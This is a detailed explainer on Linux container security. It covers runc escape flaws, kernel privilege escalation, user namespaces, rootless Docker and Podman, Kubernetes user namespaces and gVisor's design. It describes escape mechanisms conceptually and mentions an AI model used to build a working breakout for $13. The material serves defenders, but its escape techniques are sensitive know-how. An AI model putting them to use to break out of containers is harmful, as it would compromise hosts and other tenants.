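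Edge called the flaw a "massive hole" for containers whose root user is also the host's root user. Most containers at the time were set up this way. He and the developers of LXC, an older container system, call these "privileged containers". A default Docker container is privileged in this sense even without the `--privileged` option. Edge reports an LXC maintainer's view that privileged containers will never be truly secure, which therefore applies to Docker's defaults.

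CVE-2024-21626 happened because runc kept a handle open for too long. A process that opens a file or directory gets a handle to it (a file descriptor in Linux), which it can keep using without looking up the path again. runc had marked its handles to close automatically when the container's program started, but it set the program's working directory before then, while a handle to part of the host's file system was still open. A new process in the container could therefore end up with a working directory on the host, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *runc vulnerable to container breakout through process.cwd trickery and leaked fds* (2024). A default container protects the user's SSH keys because no path inside it leads to them, but a process with a working directory on the host has such a path.

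Sarai (2024) explained in *runc* that operators had no general workaround except to run only trusted images and never use `runc exec`. User namespaces and SELinux would limit the damage but would not prevent the escape. Version 1.1.12 fixed the flaw. runc now closes its internal handles before it starts the program and checks that the working directory is inside the container.

The three flaws of November 2025 all got around the runtime's protection of sensitive files in /proc. runc covers some of these files with harmless mounts. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-31133* (2025), which carries runc's own advisory, these mounts mainly protect against a root user in a container without a user namespace.

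- In CVE-2025-31133, runc took the harmless cover from the container itself. An attacker who replaced it with a link at the right moment caused runc to mount the link's target instead, and to make it writable.
- In CVE-2025-52565, runc made the same mistake when it set up the container's console.
- In CVE-2025-52881, an attacker could redirect what runc wrote. runc writes to /proc when it applies an AppArmor or SELinux label or changes a kernel setting, and the text could end up in a different /proc file from the one runc intended.

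Being able to write to the wrong file in /proc can be enough for a full escape. A kernel setting under /proc/sys names a helper program to run when a process crashes. Sarai (2025) notes in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* that the kernel starts such helpers outside all namespaces and with full privileges on the host. An attacker who can change the setting from inside a container can therefore make the kernel run a program of their choice as root outside it. Writing to another file, /proc/sysrq-trigger, can crash the whole machine. Both were on Walsh's 2014 list, and the 2025 flaws undid the read-only protection that the runtime gives them.

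An attacker could also use the redirected writes to keep AppArmor from restricting a program. If runc writes the AppArmor label to the wrong place, the label never takes effect. On most systems with AppArmor, the program then runs with no AppArmor restrictions, according to GitHub Advisory Database's *runc container escape and denial of service due to arbitrary write gadgets* (2025). The label could also crash the host if runc wrote it to the control file, even if it was just docker-default, the name of Docker's standard profile.

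Sarai's advisories are unusually clear about which other defences would have helped against each flaw. The user namespaces in this table exclude the host's root user.

| Flaw | User namespaces | AppArmor, default profile | SELinux, default policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-5736 | Stop it | Doesn't stop it | Stops it for Podman and for one of Fedora's two Docker packages |
| CVE-2024-21626 | Limit the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
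| CVE-2025-31133 | Stop it | Stops it, unless the attacker also uses CVE-2025-52881 | Doesn't stop it |
| CVE-2025-52565 | Stop it | Doesn't stop it | Should stop it, unless the attacker also uses CVE-2025-52881 |
| CVE-2025-52881 | Not among the listed defences, but rootless mode blocks the dangerous writes | Doesn't stop the full attack | Doesn't stop the full attack |

AppArmor and SELinux would each have stopped one of the 2025 flaws if the attacker had known only that flaw. But runc applies their labels, so an attacker who could interfere with runc could get rid of the labels too. Frazelle's argument for several layers assumes that an attacker has to defeat them separately, and here a single flaw in runc could defeat two.

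Running the program as a non-root user is a more effective part of Gravi's hardening. Only root can write to the sensitive files in /proc, so Sarai lists this measure, with `no-new-privileges` set, among the defences against CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565. The operator should set the user explicitly, because an attacker who writes an image is unlikely to choose a non-root user.

All three flaws require a container with custom mount settings, which a Dockerfile, the recipe for building an image, can contain. Tõnis Tiigi of Docker showed that a Dockerfile was enough to exploit the flaws, so a developer could lose control of a machine just by building a stranger's project. Sarai had thought that people who don't run images from unknown or unverified sources were safe. CNCF considers the flaws most critical where people can run untrusted or unvetted images, and cites shared systems on which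 users define their own containers as one setting at risk. It adds that in Kubernetes, an attacker who escapes from one container may gain control of the other containers on that machine and could go on to compromise the entire cluster.

runc's maintainers have to fix flaws like these, Linux distributors and cloud providers have to ship the new version, and operators have to install it. The fix of November 2025 took more than 20 patches. It came out in versions 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. The project no longer supports the 1.1 series, which had received the repair of 2024, and left it unpatched. Distributors may still repair an old version themselves. Red Hat's fix for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 is dated 13 November in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-31133*, eight days after the public announcement. Installing an update like this is fairly painless, because runc is an ordinary program and every container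 that starts afterwards uses the new version. The host doesn't need to restart.

Other runtimes had similar problems. Sarai described the flaws as "very easy-to-make logic flaws" and alerted several other projects, including crun, which Podman can use instead of runc. The developers of crun and a third runtime, youki, prepared patches. LXC appeared to have some similar bugs, but its maintainers don't treat them as security issues because their policy is that a container without a user namespace is fundamentally insecure. So runc's maintainers defend this kind of container as a security boundary, while LXC's don't.

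This kind of flaw has been hard to eliminate. A 2019 fix for an earlier form of CVE-2025-52881 made runc check that it was writing to a real `/proc` file, but not that it was the right one. The maintainers knew this was not enough. They had discussed the stronger attack at conferences as future work and were still building a defence when two people independently reported it. In 2019, Sarai had also said that new kernel restrictions on path lookup would help with many kinds of runtime problems. Linux has since added a system call for this, `openat2`, and the 2025 fixes rely on it. Because attackers could redirect runc's writes, the maintainers also audited every write operation in runc, and Sarai reported no other problematic ones.

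runc isn't the only program that handles a container's files from outside, however. The security site The CyberSec Guru reports in *CVE-2026-17106* that a flaw in `docker cp`, the command that copies files between a container and the host, allowed a container to overwrite files on the host. It credits the security company Imperva with using this to replace runc, which would be much the same outcome as in 2019, and gives Docker Engine 29.7.2 as the repaired version.

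### Flaws in the kernel

All the restrictions on a container are stored as data in the kernel's memory. For each process, the kernel keeps a record of the user ID, capabilities, namespaces and seccomp filter, and it checks this record to decide whether to allow a system call. If a bug lets a program write to kernel memory, the program may be able to change its own record to list the host's root user, every capability and the host's namespaces. The kernel still runs the same checks, but it runs them against the altered record and so allows actions it would otherwise have blocked.

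This is why the layers fail together. The kernel enforces the capabilities, the filter and AppArmor, so one successful write can be enough to make all three ineffective. Some kernel flaws can be exploited without changing the record. A few, for example, let a program get the kernel to start one of its privileged helper programs with input the attacker has chosen.

The layers still matter before this point. An attacker can use a bug only if the program can reach the code that contains it, and capabilities and filters both put some of the kernel's code out of reach. For example, Docker's block on io_uring keeps a program in the container from reaching any flaws in that code, though it doesn't fix them.

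The filter doesn't help if a program can reach the flaw through a system call that the filter allows. It has to allow many, because almost every program needs to read files, allocate memory and open network connections. Except in simple cases, the filter also can't distinguish harmful requests from normal ones, because it sees only the call's number and the numeric arguments passed with it. If an argument is a memory address, the filter can't read the data stored there, so a malicious request can look identical to an ordinary one. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), a post about the kernel flaw known as Copy Fail, says that "your default controls probably aren't stopping it".

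The number of system calls a filter blocks is a poor guide to its value, partly because that value depends on where people will find flaws in future, which nobody knows when writing the filter.

A local privilege escalation, a kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user become root on the same machine, doesn't always allow a container escape. The attacker may become root inside the container and still have only the container's capabilities and its view of the file system. Escaping may take more work, or may not be possible with that flaw. Red Hat's *Fragnesia and friends* describes using Copy Fail against a container on OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes product. The exploit gave root inside the container almost immediately but couldn't be used to reach the host.

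This is a counterexample to the idea that any kernel flaw ends a container's protection. But it is one person's failed attempt, described by the company that sells the product, and someone with more time or a different technique might have succeeded. The same article suggests that operators often have to rely on such luck. It counts four major privilege escalation flaws in Linux within roughly 14 days in the spring of 2026, all variations on one pattern.

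Kernel developers have to write the fix for a flaw of this kind, the distributor has to package it, and the host's operator has to install it, which normally means restarting the machine and every container on it. The people who build an image can't help, as Broadcom told its customers, and neither can a customer who runs containers on somebody else's host. Sometimes the operator can switch off the faulty part of the kernel in the meantime. When a flaw turned up in the code that connects Linux to Windows file servers, Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-005 CIFS Upcall Privilege Escalation* (2026) pointed out that operators could disable this code on the many systems that don't need it.

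### McCune's test

That flaw, which became public on 29 May 2026 as CIFSwitch, is the basis of the most pessimistic recent judgement on containers by a specialist, Rory McCune. He accepts the usual view that containers isolate less well than virtual machines because the kernel exposes more code, but he thinks this weakness has become faster and cheaper to exploit. Writing a container escape used to take a skilled person a lot of time, which limited how often anyone did it. In *Do containers still contain?*, McCune (2026) reports that an AI model turned the published flaw into a working container breakout in two hours, for $13.

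McCune concludes that if an operator uses untrusted images, or an attacker might be able to run code in a container, "you can't rely on that container for isolation at all". The operator should assume that the attacker can reach the host. He advises people to check whether their use of containers still fits the threats they face, not to stop using them.

"At all" is a stronger claim than one experiment can support. Somebody else had already found the flaw, explained it in detail and published code that used it to become root on an ordinary machine. The model extended that work to containers. This one case is weak evidence of how many other flaws could be extended in the same way, and the Red Hat author's failure with Copy Fail suggests that the answer may depend on how the container is set up. OpenShift by default runs programs as non-root users under SELinux, which is much stricter than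 plain Docker.

The cost matters more than the count, though. Part of the case for containers was that escaping one took effort. An attacker was unlikely to waste a valuable kernel exploit on a game like contained.af, and that reluctance gave ordinary companies some protection too. But an attacker has no reason to save an exploit that costs $13, and might try it on anyone who hasn't installed the fix.

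Prompt patching removes much of this risk. A fix for CIFSwitch already existed when McCune ran his test, and servers with the fix installed were safe from this breakout. Red Hat has since released fixes for all its affected products. But McCune published his post five days after the flaw became public, and many organisations take longer than that to restart their servers with a new kernel. In the past, they often had some time between the announcement of a flaw and the first container escape that used it, but that time may now be very short.

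Patching also doesn't protect against flaws that only an attacker knows about. McCune's test didn't involve one, but he notes that people now use AI models to find vulnerabilities as well as exploit them. If so, operators can expect more announcements like the four in two weeks, each requiring a kernel update and a restart.

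## User namespaces and rootless mode

According to Sarai, user namespaces would have stopped three of the five serious runc flaws published since 2019 and limited the damage from a fourth. Docker still leaves them off by default, so root in an ordinary container is the same user as root on the host. A root process that breaks out of the container is therefore still root (Kubernetes, 2026).

A user namespace separates root in a container from root on the host by mapping user IDs in the container to different IDs on the host. Several different container setups rely on this mapping. User namespaces also introduce a security risk, which led some Linux distributions to restrict them.

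### Translating user numbers

Linux identifies users by number. According to the Linux man page *user_namespaces(7)*, the kernel keeps a translation table for each user namespace. Each line gives a starting user number inside the namespace, the corresponding number outside it, and how many consecutive numbers the line covers. When a program in the namespace opens a file, the kernel translates the program's user number to its host number and checks the file's permissions against that. When the program looks up a file's owner, the kernel translates in the other direction. A program can therefore be root inside the namespace, and install packages as root would, while counting as an ordinary user on the host.

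Some host users have no number inside the namespace. Their files appear to belong to a user called "nobody", and the program gets only the access that each file's permissions give to everyone. In a rootless container this includes every file that belongs to the host's real root, as Walsh (2019) explains in *How does rootless Podman work?*

An ordinary user who creates a user namespace can map only their own user ID into it. Many container images contain files that belong to several users, so container tools need more IDs. Most distributions reserve 65,536 extra IDs for each account and list them in /etc/subuid. Podman calls a small privileged helper program to map this range into the namespace. Walsh warns that the range must not overlap with the IDs of real accounts, because a container could then become one of those users and read or change their files.

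### What root can do inside the namespace

A process that creates a user namespace gets every capability inside it and none outside. Whether a capability applies to a resource depends on which user namespace owns that resource. Each network, mount or hostname namespace belongs to the user namespace its creator was in. When a program tries to change its hostname, for example, the kernel checks whether the program has the required capability in the user namespace that owns its hostname namespace. Root in a container may therefore be able to change the container's hostname, configure its network interfaces and mount temporary file systems, provided the container software hasn't dropped the capabilities for this.

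Some resources don't belong to any namespace, and for these the kernel requires privileges in the host's original user namespace. A program in a container with its own user namespace therefore can't set the date, load a kernel module, create a device file or mount a file system from a real disk, whatever capabilities it has there. Mistakenly adding SYS_MODULE to a default Docker container could let a program load its own code into the kernel, but adding it to a container with its own user namespace has no effect.

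### Who an escaped process becomes

Suppose a developer has user ID 1000 and a reserved range of IDs starting at 100000. The table shows which host user a program in the container would run as with an ordinary Docker daemon, with Docker's `userns-remap` setting (which adds a user namespace to each container), and in rootless mode.

| User in the container | Ordinary Docker | Docker with userns-remap | Rootless Podman or Docker |
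|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 0 (root) | 100000 | 1000 (the developer) |
| 1 | 1 | 100001 | 100000 |
| 26 | 26 | 100026 | 100025 |
| 1000 | 1000 (the developer) | 101000 | 100999 |
| n, above 0 | n | 100000 + n | 100000 + (n − 1) |

Docker's *UID/GID mapping* gives the two formulas. They differ by one because rootless mode maps root in the container to the developer's own UID, so the reserved range starts at container UID 1.

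A root process that escapes from a rootless container runs on the host as the developer, who owns the SSH keys and the source code. Walsh writes in an article for Red Hat that such a process could read the secrets in `~/.ssh` and `~/.gpg` unless SELinux blocks it. The host's system files are safe from it, but on a laptop the attacker may well have wanted the keys.

Remapped root has user ID 100000 on the host, which belongs to no real account, so it owns none of the developer's files. A process with this ID can still read any file that is open to everyone and use the network, so Docker slightly overstates the protection when it says that the process has "no privileges on the host system at all". The process may also own other containers' files, because Docker applies one mapping to the whole daemon and gives the remapped user ownership of the directories where it stores them. An escape could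 therefore expose those containers' data.

The developer also appears in the second column. Without a user namespace, user 1000 in the container is user 1000 on the host, and many distributions give that number to the first account they create. An operator who uses `--user 1000:1000` to avoid root may therefore be running the program as the developer. It is safer to use a number that no host account has, such as 1234 in Gravi's example.

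### Four ways to run without root

People often describe all of the following as running containers without root, although in two of them a daemon still runs as root on the host.

**A non-root user in the image.** The image or the `--user` option names a non-root user, and an ordinary Docker daemon starts the container. The daemon and runc still run as root, so a flaw in either could give an attacker real root. Even so, this arrangement would have helped against three of the five runc flaws. The 2024 flaw could still have given the program access to the host's files, with the rights of the host account with the same user ID. Networking, storage and resource limits keep working, and the main problem is programs that expect to run as root.

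An administrator turns on userns-remap for the whole Docker daemon, which still runs as root. A process that escapes its container through a flaw in runc usually reaches the host as user 100000, who can't write to the sensitive files in /proc. Remapping probably helps less against flaws in how the daemon handles files, such as the one in `docker cp`, because the daemon writes the files as root.

Networking and resource limits work normally, but Docker's *Isolate containers with a user namespace* lists several features that don't. Containers can't share the host's process or network namespace, and `--privileged` works only if the operator turns remapping off for that container. These restrictions are partly an advantage, since they rule out some of the options that give a container access to the host. Some storage plug-ins also fail, and the operator has to set the ownership of shared folders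 in advance. Existing images seem to disappear when the operator turns remapping on, because Docker switches to a separate storage directory. The operator can exempt one container with `--userns=host`, but the files in its image keep their translated owners. This can break `sudo`, which checks that root owns its program file.

In rootless Docker, the daemon, runc and the containers all run as the developer, inside a user namespace. According to Docker's *Rootless mode*, this is meant to limit the effect of flaws in the daemon and the runtime. An attacker who exploits such a flaw, or gains access to the daemon's socket, gets the developer's account instead of root. A developer worried about this could run containers from a separate account with nothing valuable in its home directory.

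More things stop working than with remapping, according to Docker's *Troubleshooting*:

- Networking is generally slower, because an ordinary program handles the traffic instead of the kernel. Containers can't use host ports below 1024 unless an administrator changes a setting.
- Docker's usual storage driver needs Linux 5.11 or later. Docker can't keep its data on an NFS network drive, though this applies to ordinary Docker too.
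- Resource limits need version 2 of control groups and systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux systems. With version 1, Docker *ignores* `--memory`, `--cpus` and `--pids-limit`, so a program can fill the host's memory even though the operator set a limit.
- AppArmor doesn't work, so the container loses that layer.

Docker suggests `--net=host` for people who find the network too slow, but warns that it may be undesirable for security reasons. Before version 29.5, the option gave a rootless container the daemon's separate network. It now gives the container the host's network, so anyone already using the option may expose more services after upgrading.

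Podman has no daemon. When the developer starts a rootless container, Podman creates a user namespace, becomes root inside it and sets up the container from there. Walsh stresses that the developer gains no privileges from this except the extra user IDs. An attacker who exploits a runtime flaw again gains access to the developer's account. Having no daemon is less of an advantage over rootless Docker than over ordinary Docker, because rootless Docker's daemon isn't privileged either. But it does mean that an operator can't share a daemon socket with a container by mistake.

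Rootless Podman has limits similar to rootless Docker's. It can't use low ports without a change to the system, can't set resource limits under version 1 of control groups, and can't create device files even in privileged containers. Its default networking tool since version 5.0 copies the host's main IP address, so containers can't connect to that address and need extra configuration to reach each other. Rootless Podman also doesn't work with home directories on NFS, because the file server enforces ownership without access to the user ID translation.

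File ownership confuses people most. Walsh describes a developer who wanted a program running in a container as the postgres user, number 26, to write to a folder in his home directory. It couldn't, because the developer owned the folder and the container's user 26 was user 100025 on the host. The developer couldn't give the folder to 100025 either, since Linux doesn't let ordinary users give files away. The solution was `podman unshare`, which runs a command in the same user namespace as the container, where the developer is root and can give the folder to user 26.

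### What user namespaces cost

Since Linux 3.8, ordinary users have been able to create user namespaces. Before that, mostly only root could call the kernel code that sets up firewalls, network interfaces and mounts. A bug in that code mattered less then, because root already controlled the machine. User namespaces let any program become root in its own namespace and call the same code.

Unprivileged user namespaces can be dangerous even if the feature itself has no bugs. Loutfi (2023), writing for Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, explains in *Restricted unprivileged user namespaces are coming to Ubuntu 23.10* that a bug in any privileged part of the kernel is enough if namespaces let an unprivileged user reach it. Grattafiori (2016), in *Understanding and Hardening Linux Containers*, had already predicted more flaws in this area because user namespaces were new and dealt with complex,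 high-risk parts of the kernel.

The prediction was right. In a discussion published by Openwall (2024), the security researcher Solar Designer wrote that exploiting many kernel flaws requires the NET_ADMIN capability in a namespace. He cited CVE-2024-1086, a flaw in the kernel's firewall code that had recently been exploited. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* describes another flaw, CVE-2025-38617, which had been in the kernel's networking code since 2005. An attacker needed only the NET_RAW capability, which a user namespace provides, to take over the machine and escape from a container. Root has NET_RAW by default in Docker containers but not in Podman ones, so in Docker it seems able to reach the faulty code without a new namespace.

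Debian, which Ubuntu is based on, kept unprivileged user namespaces off by default for years. According to Cloudflare, it did this with its own kernel patch, which the kernel's developers never accepted into the main version. One objection to a similar proposal was that it couldn't make exceptions for individual applications. Such exceptions matter for browsers like Chrome and Firefox, which use user namespaces. Loutfi notes that the feature helps applications build more secure sandboxes. Turning it off can therefore remove a protection that many people rely on every day.

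Ubuntu's compromise was to decide program by program which ones could use unprivileged user namespaces. Its version of AppArmor has a rule that allows this, and Canonical wrote profiles with the rule for the programs it knew needed it. Users could turn the restriction on in Ubuntu 23.10, and Ubuntu 24.04 applies it by default. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* acknowledges that the restriction doesn't directly stop kernel exploits and only reduces the code they can reach. In March 2025, the security company Qualys reported three ways around it in an advisory that Openwall (2025) published. Each gave a local attacker full capabilities in a new namespace.

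### How many exploits need them

Loutfi's main figure is that 44% of the exploits in a Google report needed unprivileged user namespaces. Her source is a blog post by Google (2023) about 42 exploits that researchers submitted to its reward programme for Linux kernel flaws, but the post doesn't give that figure. No whole number out of 42 rounds to 44%, so Canonical may have counted a different set, perhaps from the public spreadsheet of submissions that Google mentions.

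Google's headline figure is that 60% of submissions in the year before the post exploited io_uring, which Docker's filter now blocks. Of the $1.8 million Google had paid since the programme began, about $1 million was for io_uring flaws. The 60% may overlap with the percentage for user namespaces, because one exploit can use both.

If the 44% is roughly right, blocking unprivileged user namespaces would have stopped many of these exploits, but not most. Even that may be too optimistic, because researchers used what was available on Google's test machines, and some might have found another route if they had needed one. But Google seems to think the other routes are harder. In a version of its rules from about 2024, Google offered a base reward of $21,337 for an exploit against a recent kernel, and another $20,000 if it worked without unprivileged user namespaces.

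Edera's *User Namespaces Are Not a Security Boundary* concludes that "user namespaces trade UID isolation for kernel attack surface". Edera sells a competing kind of isolation, but this is a fair description of a machine on which any program can create a user namespace. It describes userns-remap less well, because the root daemon creates the namespace and the operator can therefore forbid unprivileged programs from creating their own while still using UID translation. Debian and Ubuntu have a setting for this. Solar Designer complained that on other distributions the usual setting also disables user namespaces for root.

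Rootless Docker and Podman start as unprivileged programs, so they can't avoid this trade-off as easily. On Ubuntu 24.04, rootless Docker needs an AppArmor profile that exempts it from the restriction. To run the container runtime without root, the operator has to expose more of the host's kernel code. That seems worthwhile on a developer's own machine, where the alternative is often membership of the `docker` group, but less so on a server where many strangers have accounts.

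### Creating a namespace from inside a container

A hostile program in a container could try to regain the capabilities Docker removed by creating a new user namespace. Docker's default seccomp filter is meant to prevent this. Programs can create namespaces with three system calls: `unshare`, `clone` and `clone3`. The filter blocks `unshare`. It has to allow `clone` because programs also use it to start ordinary processes, but it can read the numeric argument that requests a new namespace and block only the calls that include such a request. `clone3` keeps its options in memory, where the filter can't read them. Docker therefore rejects every `clone3` call as if the kernel didn't support it, and programs normally fall back on `clone`.

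This is probably one of the filter's most useful effects. On a host that allows unprivileged user namespaces, a flaw that needs NET_ADMIN in a namespace is much harder to reach from a default container than from an ordinary account.

The protection disappears if the operator turns off seccomp or uses privileged mode. Adding SYS_ADMIN also makes the filter allow these calls. Operators may do this because a browser in a default container can't use a user namespace for its own sandbox. Some tools that run containers inside containers have the same problem.

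### Gravi's case for a non-root user

Gravi thinks running the program as a non-root user is arguably stronger than remapping in one important way. Remapping helps when an attacker escapes, because root in the container becomes an unprivileged user on the host. Until then, the attacker is root in the container and can read its secrets, change its files and interfere with its other processes. A program that runs as a non-root user was "never root anywhere", so the damage is smaller whether or not the attacker escapes. He also cites Debian's long reluctance about user namespaces as a reason not to treat them as a complete solution.

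This is convincing for most applications. A web server's container may hold a database password and customers' data, and an attacker who gets those has little reason to escape. Docker's documentation also recommends running as an unprivileged user if possible, and remapping the containers that have to run as root. But "never root anywhere" is true only of the program, since the daemon and runc still run as root on the host. It also holds only if the program can't become root later through a setuid file, which is why Gravi adds `no-new-privileges`.

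The two measures work well together because the non-root user limits what an attacker can do inside the container, while the translation ensures that the user's number doesn't belong to a real person on the host. In the table, user 1000 becomes 101000 under userns-remap and 100999 in rootless mode, and neither number belongs to an account. The combination matters most in rootless mode, where root in the container runs as the developer's account on the host. Walsh recommends a non-root user there too, because an escaped process would then have only the same access to the developer's home directory as everyone else. An attacker who becomes root inside a remapped container is still only user 100000 on the host.

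### User namespaces in Kubernetes

Kubernetes support for user namespaces became stable in April 2026 with version 1.36, ten years after contributors opened the first proposal. According to the blog post *User namespaces graduated stable in Kubernetes 1.36*, the first experimental version came in release 1.25 and supported only pods without stored data, and the feature has been available without a special switch since 1.33. A pod gets a user namespace only if its description includes `hostUsers: false`.

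File ownership was a large part of the delay. Early versions had to change the owner of every file in a pod's storage volumes before the pod could start, which could take a very long time for large volumes. Newer kernels can translate the owners when they mount the volume, leaving the files on disk unchanged. In practice this needs Linux 6.3 or later and doesn't work with NFS volumes, according to Kubernetes' *User Namespaces*.

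The design improves on userns-remap because each pod on a machine gets its own range of user and group IDs. A process that escapes from one pod therefore doesn't own the files of another. But the design also translates the IDs on volumes, so files in a volume have the same owners as they would without a user namespace, even if the volume is a directory on the host. Root in the pod can therefore write to that directory as root, and the user namespace doesn't protect the files in it.

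Kubernetes pods with a user namespace can't share the host's network, process list or inter-process communication. *KEP-5607* proposes an exception for the network, which Kubernetes 1.36 includes as an experimental feature.

Kubernetes also relaxes some of its security rules for pods with a user namespace. Its strictest standard policy normally requires programs to run as a non-root user, but not in these pods. The Kubernetes project says this isn't a security concern, because root in the pod never corresponds to a privileged user on the host. Gravi's objection still applies, since a program running as root has root's power over everything inside its container.

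The announcement also lists as a benefit that operators can now give a pod capabilities such as NET_ADMIN that apply only to the pod's own resources. This is much safer than a fully privileged container. But NET_ADMIN is the capability Solar Designer singled out, and a program that has it can call the firewall code that contained CVE-2024-1086. The user namespace limits what the program is allowed to change, but an attacker who exploits a bug in that code may still gain control of the kernel.

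## gVisor: a second kernel in user space

User namespaces and seccomp filters restrict a program in a container, but the system calls it can still make go to the host's kernel. gVisor, which Google released as open source in 2018, puts a second kernel between the program and the host's kernel. This second kernel, the Sentry, runs in user space, the unprivileged part of the system where ordinary programs run. It carries out the container's system calls with its own code and calls the host's kernel only when it needs something from the host.

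### The Sentry and the Gofer

Google's developers wrote the Sentry from scratch in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the language of the Linux kernel. The Sentry has its own memory management, file systems, process management, signals, namespaces and network stack (the code that turns a program's data into network packets).

gVisor's introduction for security researchers gives two examples. When a program asks for its process ID, the Sentry looks it up in its own list of processes and returns it without making a system call to the host. The program doesn't appear in the host's process list. When a program waits for data from another program in the same sandbox, the Sentry may call `futex` on the host to make a thread wait. The Sentry makes its own system calls to the host but never passes on a call from the container.

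The host's kernel treats the Sentry as an ordinary process and restricts it with the same tools that Docker uses on containers. The Sentry runs in its own user namespace with few capabilities, an empty root directory and a seccomp filter. A log in *Gvisor inside* (2018) shows a filter that allowed 55 system calls, not including `open` or `socket`. The list has since changed, but the filter can be narrow whatever the container runs, because it only has to allow the calls that the Sentry itself needs.

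The Gofer is a separate process with slightly more privileges that manages a container's files. gVisor starts one for each container. Containers in the same sandbox, such as those of a Kubernetes pod, share one Sentry.

### Opening a file

Suppose a program in the container opens a source file in a folder that the operator has shared from the host.

1. The program makes an `openat` system call. gVisor intercepts it before the host's kernel carries it out and hands control to the Sentry.
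2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own file system and checks whether the program may open the file. If the Sentry provides the file itself, as it does with those in /proc, it finishes the job alone.
3. This file is on the host, so the Sentry makes an `openat` call of its own. The call starts from a directory that the Gofer opened and handed over when the container started.
4. The host's kernel opens the file for the Sentry, and the Sentry gives the program a file number from its own table. When the program later reads the file, the Sentry makes a `read` call to the host and passes the data on.

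Step 2 removes a common weakness of ordinary containers. In Docker, /proc comes from the host's kernel, and the three runc flaws of 2025 all let attackers bypass runc's protection of it. In gVisor, a program that changes a kernel setting changes only the Sentry's copy.

Step 3 describes a mode called directfs, which became the default in 2023. Before that, the Sentry sent each such request to the Gofer, which opened the file and sent back a handle to it. gVisor (2023) traces the older arrangement to Google's internal use, where containers needed files from remote systems. Google assumes that an attacker may take over the Sentry, so it kept the credentials for those systems in the Gofer. Files on the same machine involve no such credentials, and the messages between the Sentry and the Gofer made gVisor slower.

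Directfs gives the Sentry more access to the host. The Sentry's filter has to allow `openat` and other file calls, and the Sentry gets capabilities that let it ignore file permissions. It still can't follow symbolic links when it opens a file, open the host's /proc, or get from the Gofer's directories to the rest of the host's file system. But an attacker who controls the Sentry can reach more of the host kernel's file-handling code than without directfs.

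The 2023 announcement concluded that gVisor had managed this "without compromising security", but gVisor's current *Filesystem* documentation acknowledges that turning directfs off with `--directfs=false` "increases security" and makes gVisor somewhat slower. gVisor's general overview still describes the Sentry as unable to open files directly, which is true only with directfs off.

At least one project, Dangerzone, has chosen the stricter mode. The tool converts suspicious documents into safe PDFs and has little need for speed, and its developers disabled directfs because of the `openat` call. They had to turn it back on in October 2024 because the stricter mode failed on Tails, a privacy-focused version of Linux, but disabled it again three weeks later (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024, *Commit graph*).

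### Creating a network socket

A program that wants to use the network first makes a `socket` call. gVisor intercepts it in the same way, and the Sentry creates the socket in its own network stack. The host has no matching socket, and in the default configuration the Sentry's filter blocks it from creating one.

When the program connects to a server and sends data, the Sentry's network code sets up the connection, divides the data into packets and adds the addresses. It then writes the packets to a virtual network device that gVisor set up before the program started. The host's kernel forwards them much as it would those from another machine. If the program connects to another program in the same sandbox, the packets never leave the Sentry.

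The host's kernel still processes packets whose contents the program can influence, so the program can still reach some of the kernel's networking code. But the program can't create unusual kinds of socket on the host or change their settings, which attackers have often needed to do to exploit flaws in Linux networking.

An operator can give up this protection by starting gVisor with `--network=host`, perhaps for speed. The Sentry then creates sockets on the host for the program. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* warns that the project won't count an escape as a flaw in gVisor if it relies on this option and a flaw in Linux networking.

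### How gVisor intercepts system calls

gVisor calls its methods of interception "platforms" and supports two of them, systrap and KVM.

Systrap, the default, uses seccomp to intercept system calls rather than filter them. The host's kernel stops every call from the program and sends the calling thread a signal, which hands control to gVisor. The host's kernel therefore still runs a small amount of code for each call, including the seccomp check, but not the code that would open a file or create a socket.

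The KVM platform uses the processor's virtualization features through the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. According to gVisor's *Platform Guide*, it intercepts calls faster than systrap on a physical server, but systrap is often faster inside a virtual machine. gVisor can also run without hardware virtualization. Lewis and Pratt (2020) point out in *Platform Portability* that cloud customers may have to pay for expensive machines to use hardware virtualization safely and at good speed.

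On gVisor's KVM platform, the Sentry takes the place of both the guest kernel and the virtual machine monitor. Unlike an ordinary virtual machine, the platform doesn't boot Linux or any other guest kernel, give the container a virtual disk or network card, or set aside a block of memory for it in advance. The Sentry is the same one that runs under systrap. In the mailing-list discussion *How gvisor trap to syscall handler in kvm platform ?*, a gVisor developer explains that nearly all of its code works as if it were an ordinary Linux process. The Sentry still makes a system call to the host when it needs a file.

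The choice of platform affects security as well as speed, because each platform relies on different code in the host's kernel. For example, a flaw in Linux's KVM code could affect a sandbox that uses the KVM platform but not one that uses systrap.

### What an attacker needs

One kernel flaw can be enough to escape from an ordinary container, but an attacker usually needs two to escape from gVisor. The first is a flaw in the Sentry that lets the attacker take control of its process, and the second is a flaw in the host's kernel that can be reached through the few system calls the Sentry's filter allows. gVisor's developers argue that the two kernels are unlikely to contain the same mistake because they share no code.

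A program in a default Docker container could reach a 2020 flaw in Linux's networking code because the container has the NET_RAW capability. gVisor's *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (2020) explains why the same exploit wouldn't have escaped from gVisor. The exploit depended on traffic that a machine sends to itself, which gVisor keeps inside the Sentry. If the Sentry had contained the same flaw, the attacker would have gained control of the Sentry but still been restricted by its filter. This is the developers' own analysis, but it follows from how the network stack works.

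The developers also try to make the Sentry difficult to exploit. Go has an "unsafe" mode that turns off some of its protections, and the developers keep all code that uses it in separate files so that reviewers can find it. They don't allow C code in the Sentry, restrict the outside libraries it can use, and continuously run automated tests that feed it malformed input.

The two-flaw rule has exceptions. The program runs directly on the processor, so it can exploit some hardware flaws without making a system call. It can also learn about other containers through resources they share, such as the page cache, where the host's kernel keeps recently used file contents in memory. Reading a file from the page cache is faster than reading it from disk. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (Abudraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a program could time its own reads to infer which shared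 files another container had recently used. This worked under gVisor on both platforms when the containers shared files on the host. The technique reveals patterns of activity but doesn't let a program escape the sandbox.

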